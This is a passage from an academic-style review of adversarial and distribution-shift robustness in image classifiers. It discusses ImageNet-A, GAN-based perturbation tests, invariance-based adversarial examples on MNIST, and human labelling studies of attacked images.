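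Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They consider a linear model with weights $\theta$ and two groups of inputs, "core" features that determine the answer and "spurious" ones that only correlate with it. If an attacker can change the inputs by up to $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm, the model's expected loss is

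$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon\, \|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The term $\sigma_\theta$ measures the ordinary prediction error, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The attack adds the term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, so training against it favours weights with a small norm.

Suppose the background is perfectly correlated with the object in the training pictures. The model could put a weight of 1 on the object and 0 on the background, or a weight of ½ on each, and predict equally well. For an $L_2$ attack, $q$ is also 2, so the norm of the weights is 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. Using the background makes the model safer against this attack, because the attacker has to spread a fixed budget over both features. But if the model is then shown a palace against an unfamiliar background, half of its evidence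 is wrong.

For an $L_\infty$ attack, $q$ is 1 and the norm is 1 in both cases. The attacker can change every input by the full $\epsilon$ at once, so spreading the weights doesn't lower the norm unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If the background's numbers are three times as large as the object's, the background needs a weight of only ⅙, and the norm falls to about 0.67.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers, meaning classifiers trained on images attacked within $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ limits. Across five datasets, these classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did, and the effect was stronger for $L_2$. One of the datasets, ObjectNet, consists of household objects photographed from varied viewpoints. These results are better evidence than the BigGAN experiment that the problem affects real photographs, but they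 are narrower because they mainly concern the background, not the object's shape or pose.

In the newest analysis, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) find that the trade-off holds only under some conditions. They train one linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb that data, and train a second classifier on the result. They then test the second classifier on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. When the spurious feature had matched the label only moderately often in training, $L_\infty$ perturbations made the second classifier more robust to the shift. This held even when the correlation was very strong, provided that the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. In many other cases the trade-off persisted. Because the data are synthetic, drawn from normal distributions, the result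 shows when harm is avoidable in principle, but not how often image classifiers avoid it.

None of this gives reason to expect pixel robustness to carry over to coarse changes. In Hosseini and Poovendran's recolouring attack, a pixel-robust network did about as badly as an ordinary one. Pixel robustness seems likely to make ImageNet classifiers like those that Dunn and Moayeri tested less robust to coarse changes, but this depends on the data, the norm and the kind of coarse change.

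### From "adversarial" to "context-sensitive"

The first version of Dunn and colleagues' paper defined adversarial examples as inputs designed to fool a model. It also cited Gilmer and colleagues' description of an attacker who must avoid looking suspicious. The method did poorly by that standard. People shown an altered digit beside a real one picked out the altered digit between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the layer and the type of attack, compared with 50% if they had been guessing.

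An intermediate draft described a different use for the tests, which was to find failures that involve no attacker, such as a medical system missing a brain tumour because of a scanner artefact or a change in the mix of patients. The draft suggested that regulators could use such tests to find flaws before approving a product. By October 2020 the title no longer contained the word "adversarial" and had become *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020).

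In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) perturb BigGAN's first six layers and, borrowing a term from software engineering, call the results "tests". A classifier fails a test if its answer differs from the correct label, which is Song and colleagues' condition for an unrestricted adversarial example. The "oracle problem", another software engineering term, is here the problem of finding the true label. Dunn and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments people judged about 80% of the generated tests to have kept their label, which they consider high enough to reveal faults. It is high enough if someone then checks the failures, because about a fifth of the tests would have the wrong label.

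The software framing lets testers plant a fault and check whether the method finds it. The paper's example is a classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. Changing the sky in a picture of a castle should then change the classifier's answer, even though the picture still shows a castle. Dunn and colleagues report that their method detected the faults they had planted and that existing methods, such as small pixel changes, did not. The classifier needs the same repair whether or not the changed sky counts as an attack.

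### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from the websites iNaturalist and Flickr, and discarded every picture that at least one of two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled correctly or gave more than a 15% chance of belonging to its correct class. Then they chose clear examples by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures and kept 80. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) adds that the selection by hand removed photographs showing several objects, which might have had more than one correct label.

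The classifier labelled a photograph of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the photograph contains no pumpkin. In another photograph, it labelled a dragonfly near a yellow shovel as a banana. Like ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 did badly, getting only about 2% of the set right. People had checked that each photograph was a valid example of its class, so most of these failures are probably real mistakes.

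Hendrycks and colleagues chose the ImageNet-A pictures to fool classifiers, though the photographers had no such intention. They justified calling the pictures adversarial with OpenAI's definition, in which an attacker designs the input, and with Gilmer and colleagues' point that an attacker can submit an unaltered image. Whether an ImageNet-A picture fits the attacker definition therefore depends on whether choosing an image counts as designing it. The picture doesn't fit the closeness definition, because there is no original image to compare it with. It fits Song and colleagues' definition whatever anyone intended.

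Later versions of the paper call the images "adversarially filtered" and refer to distribution shift. This wording is more exact because the researchers designed only the selection of the images. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which presents the same test set, argues that fooling many models with clean photographs reveals a practical problem, not just a theoretical one.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether pixel training helps on these photographs. In an early version of the paper, pixel training raised accuracy on them very slightly, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 89.22% to 81.88%. In a later version, with a different pixel-robust classifier, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 2.17% to 1.68%. The difference is about 37 photographs out of 7,500, in a set chosen so that ResNet-50 would get nearly everything wrong. Both results suggest that pixel training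 does little for this kind of error, but neither is good evidence of a trade-off.

### Searching for errors and meeting them by chance

The two names also go with two different measurements. If $Q$ is the distribution of images a classifier meets in use and $h(x)$ is the true label, its error rate under distribution shift is

$$P_{x \sim Q}\big(F(x) \neq h(x)\big).$$

An attack instead measures the share of starting images for which at least one permitted, label-preserving change causes an error. Suppose one in a thousand permitted variations of each photograph is misclassified. If users encounter these variations at random, the classifier is wrong 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who can search through all of them will find an error for every photograph.

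The best reason to call Dunn and colleagues' perturbed images adversarial is that the program used the classifier's own gradient to push an image of a palace towards the label "throne". Weather and faulty scanners don't change images that way. The researchers also suspected that some failed perturbations had moved the activations outside the range the generator normally produces. A table of perturbation sizes doesn't show how often such images would occur in a hospital or on the road, so calling the method a test of distribution shift is an overstatement unless someone also describes the distribution.

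On the other hand, the search only finds the error. The classifier already relied on the wrong feature, and it would make the same mistake if an identical picture arrived by accident. ImageNet-A shows that such accidents happen. Its photographs include frames of a swimming alligator in which the predicted class keeps changing as the animal moves. If engineers think of these failures as attacks, they may conclude that a system nobody attacks is safe. Dunn and colleagues' medical example is persuasive on this point, because a missed tumour harms the patient whether or not there is an attacker.

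This second argument is a good reason to study coarse changes when nobody is attacking, but the searched pictures can still count as adversarial examples, because someone made them to cause an error and judges confirmed their labels. Adversarial examples and distribution shift can also overlap. Moayeri and colleagues introduce adversarial examples as another kind of distribution shift, and the first version of Dunn and colleagues' paper mentions that pixel attacks can model the worst possible shift.

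"Distribution shift" fits a test better when the researchers choose the change without using the classifier's outputs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) averages its results over 14 "nuisance shifts", including cartoon, pencil-sketch and tattoo styles as well as heavy snow and fog. A cartoon mug is as far from a photograph in pixel norm as many attacked images are. But nobody has adjusted the drawing until a particular classifier failed, so the average measures how well classifiers handle such changes, and a low score doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched. ImageNet-A falls between the two kinds of test. Its photographs are natural, but they were selected because a classifier got them wrong, so 2% accuracy on them doesn't mean that a classifier gets 98% of natural photographs wrong.

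## Small pixel changes that alter the true label

Pixel attacks rely on the assumption that an image close enough to the original keeps its label. This assumption fails for handwritten digits when a small change turns one digit into another, and training against pixel attacks can make a classifier ignore such changes. Pixel-robust classifiers can also fail on coarse changes, as the ImageNet classifiers tested by Dunn and colleagues did.

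Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, reported that they could change what almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture showed without changing a network's internal activations. They set no pixel-norm limit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, added one, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the experiments. With $h(x)$ for the true label, an invariance-based adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ such that

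$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad h(x') \neq h(x), \qquad F(x') = F(x).$$

The classifier must label the original image correctly, and people must see a different class in the altered image, not a meaningless scrawl. Without a limit on the size of the change, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker starting from an 8 could submit any unrelated digit that the classifier misreads as an 8.

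### Turning one digit into another

An MNIST digit has 28×28 pixels, with values from 0 (background) to 1 (full ink). Tramèr and colleagues' program searches the training images of other classes for a close match to a given digit. It tries each candidate at rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 6 pixels, and various sizes and slants, since these changes rarely affect which digit people see.

Under an $L_0$ limit, the program groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only some of the clusters to the original. For one 8 whose nearest match was a 3, only one of the three clusters mattered. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the program moves every pixel towards the matching digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

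The program doesn't use a classifier, so the same images can test any classifier. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues use a simple example to explain why a robust classifier might fail. Adding grey strokes with pixel values just under 0.5 to a 1 may make a person read it as a 4. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 erases those strokes and still classifies the image as a 1. The same rounding makes it highly resistant to ordinary pixel attacks.

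### How people and classifiers labelled the digits

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. That digit didn't have to be the program's target, so the success rate can include images that people read as neither the original nor the target.

By this measure, the program changed the label of 55% of the images under the $L_0$ limit, 21% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. The hand edits changed 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. When people labeled the unaltered digits, all of them agreed on 98 out of 100.

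The 55% and 21% are probably too high for a 70% threshold. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 images out of 100. It also reports that 34 images in the $L_0$ set kept their label and 18 had no consensus. Adding the 48 to these gives 100, while adding 55 gives 107. The higher figures may include every image whose most common answer had changed.

The number of altered pixels is a poor guide to whether an image's true label has changed. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reported that people still classified about 90% of attacked MNIST digits correctly when the distortion stayed below 14.29%, or 112 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people saw with less than a quarter as many pixels, because they chose pixels that matter to people.

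The next table gives the share of successful images on which each classifier agreed with people about the new digit. Binary-ABS rounds pixels to black or white, and the sparse classifier was built to resist $L_0$ changes.

| Classifier | $L_0$ images | $L_\infty$ images, 0.3 | $L_\infty$ images, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on pixel attacks up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
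| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The gap between the first row and the others depends partly on the choice of undefended network. The undefended network in the 2019 paper scored 54% on the $L_0$ images and 0% at 0.3, no better than some of the robust classifiers. The column for 0.3 also covers only about 21 images. A better-controlled experiment trained one network design against pixel attacks of increasing size, from 0 to 0.4. The classifier's labels for the changed digits matched people's labels less often as the training attacks got larger.

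Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues. For 87% of test digits, it provably gives the original label to every image within 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96 times but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It was therefore right about at most four of the 37 digits whose true label had changed. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, the same as a classifier that never changed its answer.

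These images lie within the limit that the proof covers, unlike those that Song and colleagues used against a certified classifier. The classifier gets them wrong because it keeps its prediction the same, as the proof guarantees, even though the true label has changed.

Training on both pixel attacks and changed digits helps somewhat. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested classifiers on 100 of the hand-made digits. An ordinary classifier got 80.0% of them right, one trained on pixel attacks got 57.9%, and one trained on both got 71.0%. The classifier trained on both also had 79.0% accuracy under pixel attack. Ten people labelled the changed digits used for training, because the generating program's labels had proved unreliable.

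### Why one limit can't fit every change

A one-dimensional example shows where the conflict comes from. Let $x$ be the brightness of the strokes that would complete a 3 into an 8. At $x = 0$ the image is a clear 3, and suppose people start to read it as an 8 at 0.35. If the classifier must give the same answer for every $x$ from 0 to 0.4, then answering "3" is wrong from 0.35 upwards, and answering "8" is wrong below 0.35. Any classifier that meets this requirement will therefore make errors, however well it is trained.

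A limit of 0.3 would remove the contradiction, but it would also exclude larger changes that leave the digit unchanged, such as brightening the whole background by 0.4. The classifier might fail on those changes.

The first half of this argument is a proof that holds for any classifier and any measure of distance, assuming only that people give a different label to some image within the limit. The second half is weaker, because a small limit allows errors on larger harmless changes but doesn't make them inevitable. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error, so the trade-off comes from training and testing with a limit that doesn't match people's labels.

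A better measure of distance might avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could keep one example of each class and give every new image the class of its nearest example. A less demanding measure that ranked only small changes correctly could still be useful, and the proof doesn't show how hard that would be to build.

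It may seem odd that a classifier can miss these changes and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model in which the class $z$ is either −1 or 1 and an image has two main features:

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}z, \qquad x_2 = z \ \text{ in nearly all collected examples}.$$

The sign of $x_1$ determines the true label. A classifier that reads only $x_2$ is nearly always right on the collected data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output. But a change of just over ½ to $x_1$ alters the true label without affecting the classifier's output. The model assumes that $x_2$ predicts the label well in the collected data but poorly in the world at large. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, although it doesn't make the digit an 8. The model proves that such a classifier can exist, and the certified classifier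 suggests that training can produce something like it.

### The label claim inside the pixel attack

If the true label can change within the pixel-norm limit, the usual test of robustness gives wrong results. When a 3 is altered so that people see a 5, the test passes a classifier that still answers "3" and fails one that correctly switches to "5".

A pixel-norm attack therefore depends on the claim that the change preserves the true label, just as recolouring a mug or photographing it from above does. Readers will ask whether the label still applies after an obvious change to the mug, but in a pixel attack the limit on the size of the change is supposed to ensure that it does.

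Song and colleagues' definition and the attacker definition include the changed digits, while Hosseini and Poovendran's excludes them because their true labels have changed.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues that a classifier that matches human vision shouldn't be robust to every small change, because people aren't. One of its examples is a faint pattern that adds a parachute to a photograph.

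### The smaller limits used for photographs

A defender of pixel attacks can reply that 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large limits, which researchers use only because MNIST digits are so simple. The usual $L_\infty$ limit is 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Changes that small may almost always preserve the true label.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are always at least 0.212 apart in $L_\infty$, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit. They also proved that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is both accurate and constant within a distance $r$ of every image. They concluded that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on such data.

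But their definition of robustness assumes that every image within the limit keeps the original's label, and they measured distances only between images in the datasets. In MNIST, the classes are at least 0.737 apart, so the theorem implies that a perfectly robust classifier exists at a limit of 0.3. Yet people saw a different digit in some of the images that Tramèr and colleagues had changed by 0.3. Those images weren't in the dataset, so the measurements missed them.

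Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, set a higher threshold for label changes on CIFAR-10. They treat changes of 8/255 as preserving the label, changes of 16/255 as sometimes altering it and changes of 32/255 as often altering it. In one of their examples, a frog altered by 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but standard training still uses the label "frog". Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one method's accuracy on clean images from 81% to 65%, which they attribute to such conflicts between label and appearance.

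Later evidence suggests that even changes within 8/255 can alter the true label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier of record robustness and attacked all 10,000 test images within that limit. The classifier got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. An image counted as valid if two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

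By that fairly lenient standard, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, and the rest showed no clear object. The attack's apparent success rate was 26.3%, but its validated success rate was 19.0%.

Of the images that fooled the classifier, 72% kept their label. Poursaeed and colleagues' style edits to LSUN pictures, which had no pixel-norm limit, kept the label more often, in 98.7% of cases. The comparison is rough, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and Poursaeed and colleagues attacked an undefended network.

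Three raters from the research team labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly a quarter below their score on the clean versions, so they must have found some of the clean images hard too. Ratings from three team members are a weak basis for an exact figure. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, but this assumes that people would correctly label every image that the classifier did.

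*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect at 8/255, though with only two pictures. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain.

The classifier under attack seems to matter as much as the limit on the size of the change. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) altered ImageNet photographs of animals by an $L_2$ distance of up to 30 and showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. People's answers hardly changed when an ordinary network guided the alterations, but about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class when a pixel-robust network guided them. This fits the earlier argument about a perfect classifier.

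That result is weak evidence about the limits in common use, because 30 is ten times the limit used to train the robust network. So for ImageNet, the defender's reply may well be right at 4/255, at least for ordinary networks.

During training, Addepalli and colleagues use the classifier's own prediction on a heavily altered image, in place of a person's, to tell whether the label has changed. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that robust ImageNet classifiers are a poor substitute for human judgment. They used BigGAN to make 1,008 images, each designed so that two robust classifiers would confidently choose different classes, and asked 60 people to pick between the two classes.

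Each image was designed to make two of the four classifiers used to create the images disagree, so one of the two had to be wrong each time. On average, those classifiers therefore inevitably agreed with people about half the time. A fairer test uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.
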